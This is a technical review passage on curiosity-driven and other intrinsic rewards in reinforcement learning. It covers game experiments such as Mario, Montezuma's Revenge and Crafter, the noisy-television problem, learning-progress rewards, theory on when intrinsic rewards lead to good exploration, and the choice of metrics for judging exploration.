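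Burda and colleagues also tested whether what agents learn from curiosity helps them on a new level. They trained agents on Mario's Level 1-1, then continued training on another level, still with curiosity as the only reward, and compared them with agents that started there from scratch. On Level 1-2, which looked similar in their version of the game, earlier training helped agents with either random or inverse-dynamics features. On Level 1-3, which is harder and has a night-time colour scheme, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited, and less than on Level 1-2. This suggests that learned features generalise better than random ones, but the evidence comes from two pairs of levels in one game.

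### How much does "better than random" show?

If curiosity were unrelated to points, a curious agent might beat a random one in about half the games. The chance of 36 or more heads in 48 coin tosses is about 1 in 2,800, so luck is a poor explanation for the 75%.

Random play is a weak baseline, however. An agent that picks a new random action every few frames mostly jitters around its starting position. In many games, almost any policy that keeps moving in one direction or keeps firing could beat it, whatever reward produced that policy. A more informative baseline would be an agent trained for just as long on a meaningless reward, which would separate the effect of curiosity from the effect of behaving consistently.

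In these percentages, a game where the curious agent scores slightly above random also counts as much as one it plays well. Burda and colleagues write that their agents reached scores comparable to those of reward-trained agents "in some cases", a much narrower claim than the one about 75% of games. The share also depends on when it is measured. Over most of the training run, it was about 71% for inverse-dynamics features and 67% for random features.

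In the remaining games, some agents stayed close to random play, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with exploration in those games, or that the agent may have explored badly, but the score isn't enough to tell which.

### Do game designers align novelty with score?

Burda and colleagues were surprised by how well the agents did, and suggested that the reason is how games are designed. A designer arranges a game so that a player who improves keeps meeting new things, and awards points along the way. Seeking new things would then tend to raise the score in human-made games, though not necessarily elsewhere.

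This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results, and the experiment doesn't test it. It is supported by the fact that the agent never receives the score. If Breakout took away a point for each brick, a curious agent would play in much the same way and score below a random agent. The 75% therefore reflects the scoring rules people wrote as well as the agents' behaviour.

Tetris is a problem for the explanation because it is a human-made game in which novelty and good play conflict. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) trained two novelty-seeking agents on it, one with random network distillation and one with prediction-error curiosity. Both made increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their results got worse during training. A third agent received the opposite reward, which was higher the more closely the current state resembled what it had already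 seen in that episode. It learned to play almost perfectly without dying, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Clearing rows earns this reward because it keeps the board similar over time, whereas uncleared blocks pile up in new arrangements. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the novelty-seeking agents again got worse, while the agent rewarded for familiar states learned to dodge fireballs.

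Berseth and colleagues explain the difference by how stable a game is. In a stable game, little new happens unless the agent does something skilful, whereas in an unstable one, new things happen whatever the agent does, and the skill lies in keeping order. They measured this by comparing the entropy of the states reached by three agents: one that seeks novelty, one that avoids surprise and one that acts at random. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from that of each of the other two, which usually gave a negative result for the surprise-avoiding agent. They then added the two differences and treated a negative total as a sign of instability.

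| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise avoider minus random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Tetris, Assault and Space Invaders come out as unstable, and Gravitar and Berzerk as stable. The gaps for the other two games are too close to zero to classify them, given the spread between runs. Berseth and colleagues found that most of the Atari games they examined lack the clear negative gap. This would explain why curiosity does well on Atari as a whole, but it doesn't imply that curiosity does well in human-made games generally. It might also explain some of curiosity's failures. In Atlantis, for instance, which is not in the table, enemy ships keep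 arriving whatever the player does.

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) write in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* that progress through a game roughly corresponds to coverage of its states, but that games are also full of dangerous states that send the player back to the start. They trained agents on intrinsic rewards alone and then scored them in four Atari games and Doom. The agent trained with random network distillation often scored lower as training went on and its reward for familiar states shrank. In Freeway, Space Invaders and Doom, seeking novelty could also get it killed. An agent that avoided surprise did best in Freeway, where avoiding surprise largely means not getting hit by cars, but in the other games it hid from its enemies.

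One method alternates between two policies that control the same character. The first tries to bring about surprising situations, and the second then tries to return to familiar ones. This method beat all four of the methods it was compared with in three of the four Atari games. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related agent that learns whether to seek or avoid surprise based on which lets it change how much surprise it experiences. Agents need the option to avoid surprise because game designers have not reliably aligned novelty with score.

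### Why Mario is a special case

In Mario, nearly everything the agent hasn't seen lies further to the right, and so does the end of the level. An agent rewarded for seeing new screens therefore does almost the same thing for most of the game as one rewarded for finishing the level.

Researchers choose Mario partly because exploring it well "strongly correlates with task performance". Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) gave that reason in *RLeXplore*, where they compared eight intrinsic rewards on the game without using its score in training. The correlation makes Mario convenient for checking whether an exploration method works at all, but success there can't show that curiosity and score go together in other games, because researchers selected Mario for that property.

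Even in Mario, a curious agent's score depends on implementation details. Yuan and colleagues found that an agent trained with random network distillation scored zero when they divided pixel values by a fixed number instead of rescaling them by their running mean and spread. Almost all the intrinsic rewards they tested also failed when the rewards weren't rescaled. A low score can therefore result from a poor implementation as easily as from a mismatch between curiosity and the game.

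In a game with many possible aims, such as Crafter, novelty doesn't all lie in one direction. An agent crossing a new map sees unfamiliar terrain whether or not it stops to collect wood. It could also find novelty in caves, in fights with zombies or in odd arrangements of placed stones. Making an iron pickaxe is only one of many new experiences, and it requires a long series of steps, some of which are repetitive and give little curiosity reward. A curious agent may still make the pickaxe, but Crafter's layout doesn't steer it towards doing so the way Mario's layout steers an agent to the right.

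A low score is weaker evidence of poor exploration in Crafter than in Mario. A Mario agent with a working curiosity reward has explored little if it never gets past the first few screens, but a Crafter agent with few achievements may have explored a lot in ways that the achievements don't measure.

### The hardest Atari games

In Montezuma's Revenge, curiosity and score align in large part because an agent needs a key to get through locked doors to new rooms, and the key is also worth points.

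Burda and colleagues used random network distillation to train agents on Montezuma's Revenge without the game's score. In the best configuration, one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms, and the best return in four of the five runs was 6,700 points. The agents explored more when the curiosity reward they expected included rewards from after the end of a game, since dying then lost them only the time needed to get back. Returns later fell because the agent had no incentive to keep picking up the key and opening the doors once this had become repetitive. A falling score can thus mean that the agent has finished learning about something, and someone who looked only at the final policy would underestimate what the agent had done.

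*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stronger form of prediction-error curiosity. Its world model predicts the features of observations several steps ahead, as computed by a slowly updated copy of the agent's own feature network. These features improve gradually during training, a compromise between the fixed random features and the learned ones of the 2018 study. Trained on curiosity alone, the agent visited more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge on average, compared with 17 in the best published result for random network distillation. It reached this number even though its expected reward did not extend past the end of each game, a condition that normally makes agents more cautious.

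Guo and colleagues also tested agents driven only by curiosity on ten hard Atari games. The table shows the highest score each agent reached during training, averaged over three runs, alongside the scores of an average human and of the same method with the game score added to the learning signal.

| Game | Average human | Random network distillation, curiosity only | BYOL-Explore, curiosity only | BYOL-Explore, curiosity and score |
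|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,442 | 10,965 | 124,524 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 9.9 | 12.9 | 32.1 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 955 | 796 | 17,015 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 16,964 | 22,079 | 153,124 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,306 | 5,147 | 13,518 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | −84 | 1,499 | 25,176 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 4,309 | 5,496 | 33,131 |
| Qbert | 13,455 | 12,233 | 200,081 | 358,270 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,897 | 4,298 | 11,060 |
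| Venture | 1,188 | 400 | 101 | 1,980 |

Trained on curiosity alone, BYOL-Explore beat the average human in Alien, Montezuma's Revenge and Qbert. This is a much higher standard than beating random play, and it shows that curiosity alone can sometimes produce skilled play. In the other seven games, the agent scored below the average human, often by a wide margin. Rewarding the agent for the score as well improved its result in every game, by a factor of a little under 2 in Qbert and about 20 in Gravitar and Venture. The world model and exploration method were the same in both cases, so much of the curious agent's shortfall in Gravitar and Venture came from having no reason to pursue points.

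These figures are peak scores, which favour an agent whose score rises and then falls as its intrinsic reward fades. Guo and colleagues defend the score as a proxy for exploration, arguing that high scores in these games require visiting many different places and that counting rooms instead would take detailed knowledge of each game.

Exploration and score do not match exactly, even in Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) describes an agent that visited only slightly more rooms than one using random network distillation but earned higher returns, because it reached more of the places that give points. The gap can be wider outside Atari. Guo and colleagues tested an agent trained on curiosity alone on eight three-dimensional tasks in which it had to manipulate objects in the right order to reach an apple, the only source of reward.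 It got some reward on two of the tasks, while the same method did well on five when the reward was added to its learning signal.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, a more recent agent that trains on both intrinsic reward and the game's score. Its skills are trained on intrinsic reward alone. Wayfarer first learns features of the game that change slowly, such as which region the character is in, and then rewards one skill for increasing each feature and another for decreasing it. A separate network, trained on the score, decides when to use each skill. The score therefore influences what experience the skills learn from, so Wayfarer as a whole is not a reward-free agent.

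In Private Eye, a detective game, a single skill could steer the character through streets, parks and secret passages to a gun needed for the case by 6% of the way through training, a route that takes about 600 correct decisions in sequence. Wayfarer never achieved a positive score in Pitfall, a jungle platform game, but by 20% of the way through training it had skills for crossing a deadly puddle, jumping over holes and climbing back out after a fall.

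## Can the agent's own reward measure its progress?

A game score misses much of what a curious agent learns, but the agent's intrinsic return is also hard to interpret as a measure of progress. Return is a much clearer measure in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function stays fixed. An intrinsic reward function changes during training, and an agent can sometimes raise its return without learning anything.

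### Why the return rises and falls

As the forward model improves, the prediction-error reward falls. Burda and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable, since whatever is new eventually becomes "old and boring".

An agent's intrinsic reward can drop almost to zero because it has explored a whole building and learned to predict everything in it, or because it has spent the entire run in the first room and learned to predict only that. The reward curves can look identical in both cases. A rise is also ambiguous, since the agent may have found a new room or a source of random noise, or its model may have become worse at predicting something it used to predict well.

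*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) shows a curve of this kind for an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge. The agent's intrinsic reward fell gradually for about 20 million steps, then spiked when it entered a part of the game it had never seen. Someone who stopped the run just before the spike could easily have concluded that little was left to find.

With a count bonus, part of the decline occurs however well or badly the agent explores. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* works through a case with four possible observations, where the total bonus over H steps lies between √H and 4√H for every policy. After 10,000 steps, any agent has therefore earned between 100 and 400, or 0.01 to 0.04 per step. After a million steps, the average has fallen to between 0.001 and 0.004.

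The changing reward also makes learning harder, since the same room earns a smaller count bonus on every visit. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer and Romoff, 2023) addresses this by giving the policy extra inputs that describe the state of the bonus, such as the visit counts. The reward is then a fixed function of the agent's inputs, although it still falls as the counts grow. The agent's estimate of future reward is no better as a measure, because a bonus for reaching a new area persists in that estimate (*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, 2020).

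Returns from different intrinsic rewards also have no common scale. In the earlier worked examples, the same pair of feature vectors gave 0.25 as a prediction error, about 0.22 under APT and 0.0625 as disagreement. These differences don't show that one agent has learned more than another. Keller and colleagues compared their 24 intrinsic rewards by how good the resulting world models were and how well the agents adapted to later tasks, which at least puts them all on the same scale.

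### The noisy television

The noisy-television problem is the best-known example of an agent collecting intrinsic reward without learning. An agent in a maze with a television has a button that switches the television to a random channel. The forward model can never predict the next channel, so pressing the button always earns reward.

Let p(x′) be the true probability of each outcome x′ of an action. A perfect model assigns exactly these probabilities, so the expected surprisal is

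E[−log p(x′)] = −Σ p(x′) log p(x′) = H(p)

which is the entropy of the transition. With eight equally likely channels, this is three bits per press, however long the agent has been watching. A door that always opens onto the same corridor gives zero once the model has learned what is behind it. If the reward is squared error instead, what remains is the variance of the features, and the television is just as attractive.

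Burda and colleagues didn't see this problem in their games, so they created it in a simulated three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a curiosity reward. Without the curiosity reward, it never found the goal. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This made learning much slower with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal every time. Inverse-dynamics features couldn't be expected to filter out the television, because the agent changed the channel itself and what appeared on the screen was evidence of its action.

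An agent driven only by curiosity would have had no reason to leave the television for the goal. Burda and colleagues warn that a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or missing information can also make things unpredictable to the agent, even if nothing in the environment is random.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, separate the useful part of surprisal from the rest. For an agent with ideal beliefs about its environment, they prove that

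expected surprisal = information gain + entropy that remains when the dynamics are known

Suppose a switch always turns on the same one of two lights, but the agent doesn't know which. The first press gives one bit of surprisal, all of it information, and later presses give neither. The eight-channel television gives three bits of surprisal on every press but no information. An agent that maximises surprisal would choose the television from the start.

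Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents to maximise surprisal. In one experiment, the agent chose points at which to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were much noisier on some tiles of a checkerboard than on others. During training, its surprisal reward rose while its measurements became steadily less useful for predicting the function elsewhere, and it ended up doing worse than an agent that picked points at random. A changing reward function can't explain this, because the network that calculated surprisal was trained beforehand and stayed fixed. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, training on surprisal worked about as well as training on the task itself. When the researchers added a colour that scrambled part of the feedback, training on surprisal did worse than random guessing.

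### Rewarding improvement instead of error

The main response to this problem is to reward learning progress, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. The agent should then get no reward for watching the television if its model's predictions of it never improve.

Hou and colleagues implement this with two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the error of the *previous* version of the dynamics model would have been. The reward is

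rⁱ = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

where the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observations. If the expected error was 0.20 and the current one is 0.05, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. For a television on which both versions do equally badly, the reward averages zero.

Hou and colleagues use an expected error rather than the simpler design of saving the old dynamics model and running it on the same observation. They chose this because they prove that the simpler design can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, since the old model can predict a particular observation better than the new one by luck.

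They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions about noise and how well the model fits, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but these results still allow one experience to have a higher reward and a lower information gain than another.

The experiments are more convincing evidence that rewarding learning progress helps agents cope with noise than that it improves exploration in general. Hou and colleagues trained agents on intrinsic reward alone in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. The learning-progress agent visited the most states in both noisy conditions, averaging 1,434 when the middle room had a wall of random pixels and 1,340 when standing still produced random photographs. Without noise, it visited about 1,269, slightly fewer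 than the 1,276 visited by an agent rewarded for being far from its earlier states in the same episode.

In a version of MountainCar, where an agent drives a car in a valley, adding a source of noise reduced the learning-progress agent's coverage from 76.5% to 67.0%. Coverage fell from 91.2% to 61.0% with disagreement and from 90.9% to 12.8% with inverse-dynamics curiosity. Learning progress therefore had the highest coverage of the three with noise, but the lowest by a wide margin without it. The environment contained three sparse reward points, and the Atari agents in the same study received the game score, so neither experiment is evidence about purely intrinsic training.

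Exploring with a bad measure of improvement can be worse than not exploring deliberately. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) used a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the grid, each cell's pattern stayed the same, and in the other half it was random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

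| How the agent explored | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation on the pattern | 6.84 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

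The one-step improvement reward compares the model's error on a single pattern before and after training on it, which is very noisy. Bhaskara and Wang's method trains another network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain after training, and subtracts this prediction from the current error. The critic only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, so it can learn faster than the world model. On the random cells, it came within 5% of the correct value by step 400. But the open grid made random movement an unusually strong baseline, and Bhaskara and Wang haven't tested the method in games.

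Elmoznino and colleagues added noise and found that two other learning-progress rewards still worked. One measures how much better the model predicts everything that follows when it sees an observation than when that observation is hidden. They also proved that, in general environments, no reward calculated from a finite number of such a model's predictions always equals the information gain in expectation. An exact match becomes possible in the limit of long experiments when each result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown rules, not on the state left by the previous action.

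Even a well-measured learning-progress reward depends on the learner. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) compares learners with a fixed step size to learners that reduce their step size when a target is unlearnable. The fixed-step learners keep changing their weights in response to noise, so a reward based on weight changes continues indefinitely. A learning-progress reward of zero means only that the model has stopped improving on what the agent currently sees, and there may be much left to learn elsewhere in the environment.

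### An alarm and a distracting display

Whether a reward tracks learning during training is a separate question from whether the policy that maximises it would gather good evidence, assuming training could find that policy exactly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* answers the second question for a simple machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings.

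At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In *inspection* mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays blank. In *play* mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a colour chosen by a fair coin toss. The agent already knows how the display works, so there is nothing to learn from it. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

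One policy explores at least as well as another if someone with a record of what the first agent did and observed could use it to produce imitation records for the second, with the right probabilities to any desired accuracy, in every possible world. This person can toss coins and wait for a longer record, but doesn't know whether the alarm will ring.

A person can use an inspecting agent's record to imitate a playing agent's record by copying the alarm observations and generating the display's digits and colours from the known rule. They can't use a playing agent's record to imitate an inspecting agent's, because it may contain only silence, and no finite period of silence can rule out a later alarm.

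The *deficiency* measures how far the imitation falls short. For each imitation procedure, one finds the world in which its probabilities are furthest from the correct ones, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The deficiency is the smallest such worst-case error that any procedure can achieve. If the agent inspects with probability s, its deficiency in imitating the inspection result is

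(1 − s)/2

When the agent has inspected, the person copies the answer and makes no error. Otherwise, the person can guess by tossing a coin and will be wrong half the time, so the overall probability of error is (1 − s)/2, where s is the probability that the agent inspects. No procedure can do better, because without inspection the record so far has the same distribution whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any guessing rule therefore makes each guess with the same probability in both cases, and in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. An agent that inspects with probability 0.6 has a deficiency of 0.2, and waiting longer doesn't reduce it.

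Three familiar rewards lead to the wrong choice:

- **Count bonus.** After inspection, nearly every observation is a zero, so its count rises quickly and the bonus shrinks. Play mode spreads the observations over more labels. Over 1,000 steps, the formulas give an inspecting agent at most about 64, while an agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons gets at least 86. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips inspection.
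- **Surprisal.** The startup observation is worth two bits in either mode. After inspection, one of these bits is information about the alarm and the other is a random colour, while in play mode both are random. From then on, the active display adds one bit of surprisal every time it shows a colour, and the blank display adds none. Skipping inspection is therefore optimal for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
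- **Empowerment.** The agent can control the digit on an active display, which gives one bit of empowerment at every display step. A blank display gives none. The long-run average is (1 − s)/2 bits per step, exactly the same expression as the deficiency, so the highest empowerment return goes with the worst evidence.

### State entropy, skills and changes of belief

Other rewards fail in separate small examples. In the one for state entropy, the agent can move from a start state to one of two final states. A test action leads to the state that corresponds to an unknown bit, while a random action leads to either state with equal probability. In any given world the test always leads to the same state, so the random action gives higher entropy. Every policy that maximizes state entropy therefore takes the random action, which reveals nothing about the bit, and has a deficiency of 1/2.

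The example for DIAYN has two skills and three actions. One action reads an unknown bit, and the other two lead to recognisable places. Perfectly distinguishable skills can't share a destination, so at most one of them can read the bit. Since the program picks each skill half the time, an optimal pair reads the bit with probability at most 1/2. The pair's deficiency is between 1/4 and 1/2, even though an observer could identify the skills without error.

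Rewards for changes in belief do better. On the alarm machine, four such rewards all favour inspection under any discount factor between 0 and 1. The four rewards differ in an example with four unknown bits, which give sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals only three, one at a time.

| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
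|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

These totals are undiscounted. Each time the agent learns one bit, the probabilities of half the remaining worlds drop to zero and the others double. The total change is 1, so the absolute reward is 1. Three such updates give 3, whereas jumping from sixteen worlds to one gives only 1.88. The agent earns more for moving its beliefs in stages, even though it learns three bits instead of four. This remains true for the absolute and Hellinger rewards with any discount factor of 0.9 or more.

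### When information rewards succeed

Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this problem because their expected totals depend only on how much the agent's beliefs have changed overall, however many steps the change took. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that both totals rise with every strict improvement in exploration if

- the sets of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite;
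- the agent's initial beliefs give every world some probability above zero;
- the total covers the whole future without discounting, and the agent updates its beliefs exactly.

If some available policy can imitate all the others, the policies that maximise these rewards are exactly those that can do so. This holds even if the agent can't identify the true world with certainty.

The alarm shows why the number of worlds matters, since it has infinitely many possible delays. Over an unlimited future, every policy collects a total of two bits of information, because even an agent that only listens will eventually hear any alarm that rings. Its average uncertainty approaches zero, but at any finite time some possible alarms have yet to ring. Since the total is the same for every policy, it can't distinguish inspection from play, although a finite horizon or a discount factor below 1 restores the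 preference for inspection. The result does extend to some infinite sets of worlds under further technical conditions.

One can also build a score directly from the imitation errors. It rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it for every policy. In a test on 22 small sets of worlds, planning with a short-horizon version of this score gave a lower worst-case error than planning with the Brier reward in 18 cases and tied in two.

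These theorems concern exact optima, which a trained agent may never reach. Training could make exploration worse, but it could also improve it. For example, an agent that restarts the alarm machine thousands of times may try inspection often before settling on play, and its training data would then contain evidence that its final policy doesn't collect. The theorems show that an agent can earn a perfect intrinsic return and still explore poorly, but they don't predict how often this happens in games.

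### How intrinsic rewards change play

Trained agents have to be judged by their behaviour. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) compared agents with and without intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. All the agents also received a reward for completing the task, so the intrinsic rewards were exploration bonuses. The researchers chose maps that an agent could mostly learn without a bonus, so that they had ordinary behaviour for comparison, and trained each type of agent ten times per map.

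They tested a count bonus, a reward for the randomness of the agent's policy, and prediction-error curiosity. To measure how much each bonus changed behaviour, they calculated the share of time each agent spent in each square and added up the absolute differences from the agent without a bonus. The result, called *policy divergence*, is 0 if both agents spend the same share of time in every square and 2 if they never use the same square. A value of 0.40 means one agent would have to spend a fifth of its time in different squares to match the other.

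| Bonus | DoorKey (small) | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Policy randomness | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The changes were sometimes useful. In the small DoorKey map, where the agent must fetch a key to reach the goal, two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task, while all those with count bonuses or curiosity did. In a larger version, only agents with count bonuses ever succeeded, and they did so in four of ten runs. In FourRooms, however, all three bonuses lowered the average task reward, and the agents spent time searching rooms when they should have been heading for the goal. In the empty room, the count bonus increased coverage mostly after the agent had found a good route, when further exploration was of little use.

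Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also tried a correction that should, in theory, leave the best policy for the task unchanged, though that guarantee doesn't determine what an agent does after limited training. The correction reduced the divergence for policy randomness in RedBlueDoors from 0.99 to 0.55, but raised it for visit counts in the empty room from 0.42 to 0.79.

A high divergence isn't necessarily bad, because the baseline agents, which had no bonus, often played poorly themselves. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open two doors in order, the curious agent differed a lot from the baseline but took a more direct route. It is also unclear how much of that difference the bonus caused. The weights for curiosity and policy randomness were set to one millionth on this map, yet the agents still spent roughly 40% and 50% of their time on different squares from the baseline. Some of this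 may be ordinary variation between training runs, especially since two of the ten baseline agents never learned a good policy.

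## What can be counted in a game when the score is not the goal?

An agent's intrinsic return is an unreliable measure of how much it has learned, so researchers also count things in the game itself, such as points, rooms, places visited or tools made. The agent isn't trained on these counts, and most are easy to understand. But a person has to choose what to count, and that choice can determine which agent ranks highest.

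### The unseen score

The score is the easiest thing to record, and the experimenter can log it without showing it to the agent. The standard Atari emulator reports a score for every game, so researchers can compare agents across dozens of games without studying each one. However, the games' designers decided what earns points in order to entertain players, not to measure exploration.

Even an agent trained on the score can get a high score without playing the game as intended. Bellemare and colleagues sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore, and marked eight of the easier ones, including Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest and Road Runner, as having a "score exploit". In these games, an agent that usually takes the action it rates best and occasionally a random one finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. A curious agent that did pursue the objective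 might well get a lower score.

In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that the score doesn't show how far an agent has got before it reaches the first key.

### Rooms and levels

Bellemare and colleagues counted the rooms an agent visited in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has 24 rooms, and the game stores the number of the current room at a fixed place in its memory. The researchers read this number at every step, while the agent saw only the screen. After 50 million frames, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus had seen 15 rooms, and one without the bonus had seen two. Both agents also learned from the score, so this is evidence about an exploration bonus, not about reward-free training.

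Bellemare and colleagues' map includes every room the agent entered at least once during training. An agent could have 15 rooms on the map without being able to reach them all in one game, or to find some of them again. They write that their agent's policy "consistently navigates through 15 rooms", but the map alone doesn't show that. They also recorded how often the agent visited each room in each million frames, which is better evidence of what it could repeat.

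Room counts also don't measure what happens inside a room. An agent that dies one step past the door gets the same credit as one that crosses the room safely. Someone must also know the game well enough to find the right number in its memory, which makes the measure hard to extend to dozens of games.

Levels work much like rooms, but they usually come in a fixed order, so the number of the furthest level reached shows how far the agent has got along the designer's route. This can differ from the number of levels the agent has seen. In Super Mario Bros., for example, hidden warp zones let a player skip levels.

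### Episode length

Episode length is how long the agent lasts before the game ends. It depends on the designers' rules for dying and usually on a time limit set by the experimenter. In many games a longer episode means better play, but *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), which introduced Crafter, points out that in others the agent can survive by doing nothing. Longer episodes also didn't mean better play for the curious Pong agents that prolonged their rallies.

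Survival is harder in Crafter. The player's food, water and rest run down over time, zombies attack, and the episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. A long episode therefore requires skill at staying alive, but no other skill. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent rewarded with one point for every step it survived learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

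Episode length also affects other measures, especially the share of episodes in which an agent does something. Suppose two agents each get a million steps. One survives 200 steps on average and plays 5,000 episodes, while the other survives 1,000 steps and plays 1,000 episodes. If each collects coal in ten episodes, their success rates are 0.2% and 1%, even though they found coal equally often in the same number of steps.

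### State coverage

State coverage is the number of distinct situations an agent has reached, under a stated rule for telling them apart. In mazes and robot simulations, the experimenter usually divides the space into cells and counts how many the agent, or some object, has entered.

Mohamed and colleagues used this measure to test C-TeC, a reward based on which states tend to follow which. A simulated four-legged ant and a humanoid each explored a maze, and a robot arm could pick up a cube and move it between two bins. None received a task reward. Averaged over five runs, C-TeC covered more cells in all three environments than APT, random network distillation, inverse-dynamics curiosity and random actions. Its coverage grew with training as follows.

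| Environment | What the researchers counted | 30 million steps | 50 million steps | 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Horizontal positions of the torso | 1,119 | 1,916 | 2,500 |
| Humanoid in a maze | Positions of the torso, including height | 102 | 143 | 230 |
| Robot arm | Positions of the cube | 31,150 | 40,000 | 135,000 |

The arm's count is almost 600 times the humanoid's, but the two counts don't show which explored better because they refer to different objects in different spaces. Between 50 million and 500 million steps, the ant's count rose by only 30%, while the arm's more than tripled. The ant may have had few new cells left to reach, or it may have been stuck. Telling which requires knowing how many cells are reachable. In a separate test on a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region, Mohamed and colleagues compared coverage with the maximum, and C-TeC reached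 every square.

The results were more mixed against ETD, a method that rewards an agent for reaching states many steps away from all those it visited earlier in the episode. The two did about equally well in an ant maze. C-TeC covered more in the humanoid maze, with more variation between runs, and ETD covered more with the robot arm. In Crafter, where Mohamed and colleagues counted achievements instead of positions, C-TeC did much better. C-TeC had an advantage in these comparisons because they tried several configurations of it and kept the one that did best overall, but took ETD's settings from its original publication.

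All of these counts leave out most of the agent's state. The ant's observation contains 29 numbers, including its joint angles, and only two of them affect its coverage. If it learned to roll over or walk on three legs, the count wouldn't change. The humanoid learned to jump over the wall of its maze, which it didn't learn with any of the other methods, but this appears in the coverage figure only as some extra cells.

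Mohamed and colleagues also ran a version in which C-TeC's reward depended only on the variables they were counting, such as the position of the cube. C-TeC again had the highest coverage. This version is a weaker test of open-ended exploration, because the experimenters chose in advance which part of the world the agent would be rewarded for exploring.

Changing either the cell size or the choice of variables can reverse a ranking. For example, two robots might be on a square floor, four metres on each side, with a ball. Robot A searches every part of a one-metre square in the corner and never touches the ball. Robot B walks four metres in a straight line and dribbles the ball for the last three.

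| What the experimenter counts | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot positions, in 10 cm cells | 100 | 40 |
| Robot positions, in 1 m cells | 1 | 4 |
| Ball positions, in 10 cm cells | 1 | 30 |

Robot A explored more thoroughly, Robot B explored further, and only Robot B did anything to the ball. None of the three counts is wrong, but an experimenter who saw the results first could pick the one that favoured their method. Experimenters therefore have to choose the counting rule in advance or show that the result holds under several rules.

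When the experimenter has only images, the rule must define which ones count as the same. Matusch and colleagues, for example, shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so screens that differed only in the lost detail counted as the same.

Ji and colleagues found that the choice of variables matters just as much in the reward. They trained a simulated ant to maximise empowerment in an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, the ant went to the middle of the arena, away from the walls. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and learned skills for kicking it in different directions. The group then judged the first ant by its distance from the centre and the second by its distance from the ball. These are reasonable checks on whether the method does what the theory predicts, but an ant that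 found another way to be empowered would score poorly.

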